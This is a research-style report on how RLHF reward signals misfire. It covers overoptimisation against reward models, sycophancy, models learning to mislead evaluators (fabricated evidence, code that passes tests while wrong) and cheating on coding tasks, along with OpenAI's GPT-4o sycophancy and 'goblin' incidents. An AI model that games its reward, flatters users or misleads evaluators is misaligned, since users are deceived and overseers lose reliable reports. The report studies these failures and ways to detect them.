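The value of a better rule depends on whether the losing side finds the winning answer unacceptable or merely prefers another. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts on local and often sensitive subjects. Three participants judged the three answers to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted each of two or more answers, so a rule that kept only one winner would have discarded an answer with majority support. Chua and colleagues argue that forced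 choices can create the agreement that RLHF assumes, because the data will always contain a winner.

The 79% does not by itself support the paper's suggestion that the answers reflected different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted them at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The figure does show how often a second answer would be acceptable. If most of the retailer's 40% would accept a short answer, favouring the majority would do little harm. The retailer could find out by asking them whether a short answer is acceptable.

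Majority voting is the simplest way to combine several labels, but Xu and Jurgens note that it can let non-experts outvote experts. On a question about refund rights, for example, two annotators who guess could outvote one who knows consumer law.

Training on every rating reduced toxicity most in an experiment by Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They then processed the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Keeping every rating cut the score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, picking one rating at random by 0.146, and keeping only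 unanimous ratings by 0.039.

The smaller size of the unanimous set may explain part of this pattern, since the paper describes no control for size. The gap between averaging and majority voting is better evidence, because both rules leave one label per answer. It suggests that a majority vote discards useful information about degree. But the experiment measured toxicity, and lower toxicity doesn't mean that the model served people in the minority better. Zhang and colleagues' results also show that a reward model trained on every label may still not learn where people disagree.

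Distributional reward models try to learn disagreement directly by predicting the range of scores different people might give an answer, instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained one version to predict an average and a spread, and another to predict how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5. They tested how well each could distinguish pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5. The new ones scored about 0.16 higher, at 0.615 on MultiPref and up to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The average-and-spread model was as accurate as an ordinary one at picking the preferred answer. It could help a developer choose pairs for human review, but at 0.615 it would miss many pairs that annotators disagree on and flag many that they agree on.

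A developer can also use the range of scores to avoid answers that some people would strongly object to. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on labels from some annotators judging helpfulness and others judging harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Rating each answer by a score near the bottom of a distributional model's predicted range reduced this to 13%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. This caution suits safety problems, but it would also penalise useful answers whose style a few people dislike if developers applied it to style.

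Another rule protects whichever group fares worst. If the retailer in the home-collection example must either always or never include the sentence, this rule favours including it, because the lowest group rating is 4 with it and 0 without. But comparisons do not show where each group's scale starts. Adding 10 points to both of the smaller group's ratings would leave its choices unchanged, yet the majority would become the worse-off group and the rule would drop the sentence. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that only a weighted sum of people's rewards, possibly plus a constant, guarantees the same best policy for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. To protect the worst-off group, the retailer needs a measure it can compare across groups, such as whether customers managed to return their goods.

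Personalisation avoids the choice by giving different people different answers. In the short-and-long example, it would have to guess a customer's preference correctly more than 60% of the time to beat short answers for everyone. Xu and Jurgens's survey describes models that learn a profile of each annotator from past labels and can work with thousands of annotators who each supply only a few. A new customer has no past labels, and the survey finds that demographic details often predict individual judgments poorly, especially on less socially charged tasks. Ali and colleagues found wide disagreement within groups of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning. Asking the customer is usually simpler. A short answer that ends with an offer of more detail could suit customers with either preference, even though it was not one of the two answers the annotators could choose.

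### What a written policy can settle

Much of the disagreement among annotators is harmless to a retailer, because it can write its own rules into the system prompt and so supply information that the annotators lacked. For example, it can ask for answers of at most three sentences, in plain language and without headings. It can also decide whether late returns earn a voucher, without following the average annotator.

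Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles, such as those of Constitutional AI, bypass disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. This objection is weak when applied to a shop's house style, but stronger where the policy determines who gets help. Whoever writes the retailer's policy could overlook customers who need home collection as easily as a majority of annotators could, and a three-sentence limit might remove the information those customers need.

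Instructions also cannot resolve some disagreements. Errors were a cause in 14% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, and telling a model to be accurate does not correct what it learned from annotators who missed a mistake. Some refusals come from the vendor's safety training or classifiers, which the retailer may be unable to change. No policy covers every request, so when a customer asks something it omits, such as whether a gift card bought by a late relative is still valid, the assistant uses the tone and level of caution it learned in training.

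A clear policy can lower the assistant's test scores. Many businesses use a language model as a judge to compare answers. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about as often as when they agreed. In a separate test on vague prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.9. The team also examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In six of these, one of the models had asked the user to clarify, and the judge marked that answer down in five.

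A retailer's assistant could therefore score lower for obeying an instruction to ask for an order number before discussing a refund. Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks leave out cases where annotators disagree. In its own tests, the retailer can keep those cases and give the judge the same written policy it gives the assistant.

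## Telling when a model has been optimised too far against its reward model

After combining the annotators' labels and fitting a reward model, a developer has to decide how hard to train the policy against the score. The score keeps rising even after the answers start getting worse, so developers cannot detect overoptimisation from the score alone, and researchers have had to measure it in other ways.

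### Why a high score selects for errors

Suppose the retailer's model writes 100 answers to the same complaint and a reward model scores them all. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will average about 3.55 above the mean score, but that answer's true quality will average only 1.77 above the mean quality. The rest is error, because the top-scoring answer is usually both better than average and overrated by the reward model.

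Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect this to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For normally distributed quality and error,

expected true gain = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

In the example the variances are equal, so half of any gain in score is real. This kind of error inflates the score, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so the error cannot explain why quality falls.

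Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Suppose the retailer's annotators compared answers of 15 to 100 words, and the longer ones usually won because they included the tracking status and a next step. A reward model could learn that longer is better. That rule works for answers of up to 100 words, but training against the reward model produces 400-word answers, a length no annotator judged.

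### Measuring where quality peaks

Finding the peak requires many measurements of true quality, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard and used to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

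They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged: the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

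The coefficient a reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of answers:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| Answers written (n) | KL, in nats | d | True reward R |
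|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

True reward peaks at 147 answers, and the whole gain is gone by 24 million. Sixteen answers are enough to reach 90% of the peak. A business that has its assistant write several drafts and lets a judging model choose one can therefore overoptimise against the judge without training anything.

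For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or a KL of about 7.4 nats, and the gain returns to zero at about 55 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method may be wrong for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more labels reduced overoptimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not help, since policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. If this holds for current products, choosing a vendor's larger model does not protect a buyer from overoptimisation when the same reward model trained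 both.

The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the labels, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the labels differ from what people need. If the gold model had given padded answers higher scores, padding would have counted as an improvement.

### How far the preference data can take a model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examine how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They prove, for a simplified model, that the average gain in true reward is at most

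σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ignoring constants, the bound grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. It can do no better than pick the best relevant answer it has information about, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), the policy can move further but has no information to guide it.

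Squaring the number of comparisons doubles its logarithm and so raises the data ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 100 million to get that 41% increase. Doubling the 10,000 to 20,000 would raise the ceiling by less than 4%.

The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalise. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

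The result is good evidence that extra data brings steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the same variation, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the formula did when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two prompts for 600 comparisons to 1,000 prompts for 300,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

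Models trained without a reward model can also be optimised too far. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. They had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As they let the models move further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, win rates rose and then fell. Models with loose KL limits often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

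### Longer answers and more agreeable ones

Longer answers are the easiest symptom to see. Annotators find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes experiments in which answers grew longer with each round of training, through repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. The added length accounted for much of the measured improvement. The survey also reports that reward models for step-by-step reasoning gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

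A reward model is not always to blame when answers grow longer. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, answers grew longer during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on outcomes, without becoming correspondingly more useful. The developers then used RLHF to make them more concise. Whether a reward model makes answers longer or shorter depends on the preferences it has learned.

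Sycophancy develops in a similar way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win. A reward model trained on such data gives agreement a higher score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces what happens next. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if, among the answers the starting policy already gives, agreement and reward have a positive covariance. When each answer either agrees or doesn't,

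covariance = s × (1 − s) × g

where s is the share of answers that agree and g is their average lead in score. Any positive lead therefore pushes the policy towards agreement.

Suppose a customer insists that the retailer accepts returns for 60 days, when the limit is 30. The starting policy agrees 20% of the time. Annotators who don't know the rule prefer the agreeable answer 57% of the time, so its reward is about 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of agreement by 20, and the best policy agrees 83% of the time.

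High agreement among annotators would not rule out this bias, because they may all share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that working conditions can bias a whole group of annotators in the same way. Better models are not necessarily less sycophantic. Wang and colleagues describe a test of twelve models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in 2025 and then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic.

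### Answers that persuade without being right

Annotators are better at rejecting obviously padded answers than wrong answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes convincing wrong answers more common.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it against either a general reward model, based on preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, or one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The team chose this reward because people in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests.

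Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience evaluated programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
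|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass all of an evaluator's tests while still being wrong. When the team trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

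A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the reading results. They examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

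Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passages short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, but they found that the code had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

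The original study is therefore poor evidence that RLHF usually teaches models to mislead people. It is more relevant when the reward model cannot check the facts, which can easily happen in business. If an annotator compares two replies about a missing refund without access to the order record, they can judge only which one sounds right. A reward model trained on those labels has the same limitation.

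More recent work also finds that training on preferences can make errors harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used 200 school-level maths problems to test whether a model's explanations help readers tell whether its answers are correct, at different points in the training of the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3.1. Some wrong answers had fooled the judges when shown without an explanation. Judges correctly rejected 71.7% of these when they saw explanations from the supervised model, but only 60.2% when the explanations came from the model after preference training with DPO.

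The judges were three language models, which agreed moderately well with people in a check with 19 students (kappa of about 0.5). The two versions of Tulu also made different mistakes, so the drop may partly reflect a better model whose remaining errors were harder to spot. Customers could still benefit overall. If an assistant's error rate fell from 20% to 10% while the share of errors that customers caught fell from 72% to 60%, undetected errors would fall from 5.6% of answers to 4%.

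In Zhu and colleagues' tests, adding outside information helped readers, but rewording the explanations did not. For factual questions, that information came from a separate fact-check. The retailer could similarly show the relevant order record beside each answer about a refund.

### What the remedies achieve

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move from the starting model. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any KL divergence, the policy's gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and Lambert is more optimistic about the penalty in his textbook. Either way, the developer still has to find the right stopping point.

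A developer can check for over-optimisation by splitting the preference data in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half, then training the policy against one and tracking its score on the other. Lambert describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2022 project in which gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This check can't detect errors that both reward models share. If annotators in both halves favoured long answers, both scores would keep rising as the answers got longer.

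Ensembles also fail to correct a bias in the labels. The developer trains several reward models and uses their average or lowest score, so that a high score from one model is not enough. This reduces the effect of errors peculiar to one model, but a bias in the labels can affect them all.

Length correction adjusts the training objective so that the policy gains less from the reward model's bias towards longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested it in 2024 on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. It improved win rates after allowing for length, but the model still overoptimised, possibly more than without the correction. The policy can still exploit other errors, such as a preference for a confident tone.

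A correction for sycophancy could be equally narrow. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes stopping agreement from rising during training while otherwise keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. In the returns example, the assistant would still accept the customer's false claim 20% of the time, as it did at the start of training.

Fresh labels address the cause more directly. The developer pauses training, asks annotators to judge the policy's new answers and fits a new reward model. If the 400-word replies are worse, annotators can now say so. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds

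b × d × ln k

to the true reward. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, but costs twice as many rounds of labelling. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Wang and colleagues report a later analysis in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but helped less each time. Fresh labels also cannot correct mistakes that annotators keep making.

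Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They assume that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and train the policy for the worst true reward consistent with that. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the improvement is guaranteed to be at least

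r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy score. χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the policy has moved, and it grows especially fast when rare behaviour becomes common. Suppose training raises the proxy score by one standard deviation and χ² is 2. If r is 0.9, the policy's true reward must rise by at least 0.46 standard deviations. If r is 0.4, it could fall by 0.52. Whether a given rise in proxy score is safe therefore depends on the reward model.

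Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on RLHF with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. It achieved a better worst-case result than an ensemble. The ensemble also improved only slightly on the starting policy's true reward. The worst-case comparison favours their method because they trained it to maximise the worst-case result. They also acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. A developer that overestimates r will believe in a guarantee that does not hold.

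### Signs a buyer can check from outside

A buyer without access to the reward model can still compare two versions of a product, starting with published benchmarks. The buyer can separate benchmarks that reward a preferred answer from those that check specific requirements, because scores on the two kinds can move in opposite directions. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), training against Skywork, a leading reward model, raised scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, but lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. If a new version shows the same pattern, the buyer should ask the vendor about it.

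A reward model's high benchmark score is weak evidence that it will work well in training. In the same experiments, Skywork and another specialised reward model scored much higher on RewardBench than the checklist method, but were generally worse for training. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between how accurately DPO models ranked answers and how well they wrote them.

To check length, the retailer can send both versions the same few hundred past questions and record each answer's word count and whether it resolved the question. If answers become 40% longer but resolve no more questions, the extra length isn't helping customers. It may come from another part of training, as it did in *Rufus-Air*, or from the retailer's system prompt, so the prompt should stay the same for both versions.

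To test for sycophancy, the retailer can ask each question once neutrally and once with a false claim from the customer, such as that the returns limit is 60 days. It then counts how often the claim turns a right answer into a wrong one. If that happens in 10 of 200 pairs, the rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. Some pairs should contain a true claim, because an assistant that contradicts every customer would otherwise pass.

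Checking for persuasive errors takes two steps. Staff first approve or reject each answer from its text alone, within a minute, without knowing which version wrote it. Someone else then compares the answer with the order record. Suppose each version gets 60 of 300 answers wrong, and staff approve 20 of the old version's wrong answers but 33 of the new version's. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The new version would be no more accurate, and the retailer would need to check more of its answers against the records.

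## Two ChatGPT cases in which a reward signal misfired

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two faults that reached ChatGPT users. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with them too readily. From November 2025, newer models increasingly mentioned goblins in answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI traced each habit at least partly to a reward signal, and in both cases its checks before launch didn't stop the release.

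### GPT-4o, April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones in a single update. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The changes in the April update included better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One new reward signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

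Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time. The main signal scores agreement 0.2 lower than a correction, and each of three changes shifts the score by 0.1 in favour of agreement. With β = 0.1, the best policy agrees 3% of the time under the main signal alone and 8% with any one change. With all three, it agrees 40% of the time, compared with the roughly 19% predicted by adding up the three separate increases.

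OpenAI said in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Lambert (2025) infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and then overoptimised against it. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as happens with thumbs ratings.

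Before launch, the model did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to check abilities such as maths and coding as well as general behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare a small group's reactions to a new version with everyone else's reactions to the existing one, and the small group seemed to like the new version. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, discourages it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model felt it was slightly off.

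Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B tests preferred this version and were more likely to come back daily. Managers trusted those results over the testers' impressions and launched it.

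The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from complaints and internal data that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, had a similar fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. The company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

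### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI promised six changes to its process. The public evidence for them is uneven:

- **Treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch.** OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of deceptive behaviour, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Behaviour can therefore stop a launch, although deception is a more serious fault than flattery.
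- **Add an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early.** OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no such phase between May 2025 and August 2026, but OpenAI may have run one without listing it there.
- **Give more weight to hands-on testing.** Outsiders cannot check this, because it depends on how managers weigh opinions in private.
- **Improve offline tests and A/B tests.** OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test for sycophancy, and in October 2025 OpenAI added one for emotional reliance. A later system card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on cases that users had flagged.
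- **Measure how well models follow the Model Spec.** OpenAI has published tests for this, but says the prompts are few for such a broad document and give only a "low-resolution view".
- **Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.** The release notes now cover changes as small as fewer teaser phrases, but the entries on tone rarely mention limitations.

On the sycophancy test, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, so the model may partly have learned what the scorer detects. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These results are better evidence of a real improvement, although OpenAI does not say whether it used a different scorer for them.

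The commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a staff memo from October 2025 that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Lambert thinks the GPT-4o update was a training and measurement error, and says the people who train model behaviour are not thinking about retention. But their intentions may matter little if managers choose between versions using A/B tests that count returning users.

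### The "goblin" habit, November 2025 to April 2026

The second case began with complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff did not find this especially alarming and took no action.

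After GPT-5.4 launched in March 2026, the word "goblin" became even more common, and staff looked at where it appeared. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Staff then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with either word higher, though the figure doesn't show by how much. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI has published about the thumbs ratings, because it compares the reward's scores for different answers to the same task.

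OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 4% to 8%, the rate without it might double from 0.05% to 0.1%.

OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning carried the habit over and that reused outputs then reinforced it. Developers often use answers a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so training on them taught the model to mention goblins even more. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

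For a rare habit, a simple formula shows when this kind of loop grows:

new rate = old rate × share of examples that are reused outputs × effect of reinforcement learning

Suppose 80% of the examples are reused outputs, the rest never mention goblins, and reinforcement learning triples the rate of goblin mentions. Each round multiplies the rate by 2.4, so a rate of 0.1% reaches 1.4% after three rounds. If the developer removes nine-tenths of the affected examples each round, the multiplier falls to 0.24 and the mentions become rarer. A retailer that fine-tunes its assistant on the assistant's own past answers could make a wrong statement about refunds more common in the same way.

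In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins to test how such a habit spreads. When every example carried the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the models mentioned goblins in 39% to 51% of answers under other prompts. When the examples carried one of three more distinctive prompts, that rate was 0.4%. Training with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also largely confined the habit to that prompt. But if a model had first learned the habit with no system prompt, further training with a distinctive prompt raised the rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%.

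Given these results, the habit could plausibly have spread through reused outputs, especially if OpenAI reused Nerdy answers without the Nerdy prompt. Zhao and colleagues did not reproduce OpenAI's training, because they taught the goblin habit with written examples instead of rewards. Reinforcement learning may spread habits more easily than written examples do. In a separate experiment of theirs, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks under one prompt also cheated on 42% to 55% of tasks under other prompts, including one that told it not to cheat.

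OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction they added, which told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless clearly relevant. The habit could have come from reused outputs, from the reward itself or from both, and OpenAI's account does not distinguish between these causes.

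### How far the evidence goes

Both explanations come from OpenAI, which calls its account of the GPT-4o training an "early assessment". OpenAI could test them by retraining each model without the suspected signal and checking whether the habit disappears. It has not published such an experiment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of GPT-4o's sycophancy came from thumbs ratings and how much from the other changes. The New York Times investigation independently supports the account of how managers decided to launch, but on the cause it reports what OpenAI's own teams concluded.

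People noticed both habits before any test detected them. The GPT-4o testers had an impression they could not support with a number, and mentions of goblins were first counted because one researcher had seen a few. Automatic checks work better when the developer already knows what to count. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

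A business can repeat the GPT-4o mistake on a small scale. If the retailer chooses between two versions of its assistant by customer ratings, the version that promises more refunds may win. Staff should compare a sample of highly rated answers with the order records before switching.

### What a fixed model version protects

The April 2025 update would not have reached the retailer's assistant. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), it was available only in ChatGPT and not through the API, the interface businesses use to connect their software to a model. The March version did reach the API, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A retailer using that name would have received, without changing anything itself, a version that Altman later considered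 too sycophantic.

A name like chatgpt-4o-latest is an alias that the vendor can point to a new version at any time. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to one version. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company moved a similar alias, chat-latest, on 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

The service around a model can change even when the model's name stays the same. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers whose applications use images to rerun their evaluations. If the retailer's assistant had used either model to assess photographs of damaged parcels, it might have started accepting different claims from one day to the next.

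Snapshots also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. Preview models may get only two weeks. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. Customers' fine-tuned models shut down with their base model. A retailer that had stayed on a 2024 snapshot would have kept any faults in that version until it switched to the suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, and would then face about two years of changes at once.

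Staff who use ChatGPT itself have less control. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on a newer model. Earlier that year, OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking setting for GPT-5.2 and took 25 days to restore it.

Before changing snapshots, the retailer can repeat its checks for length, sycophancy and persuasive errors. It should keep the test questions and results on its own systems, because OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another tool.

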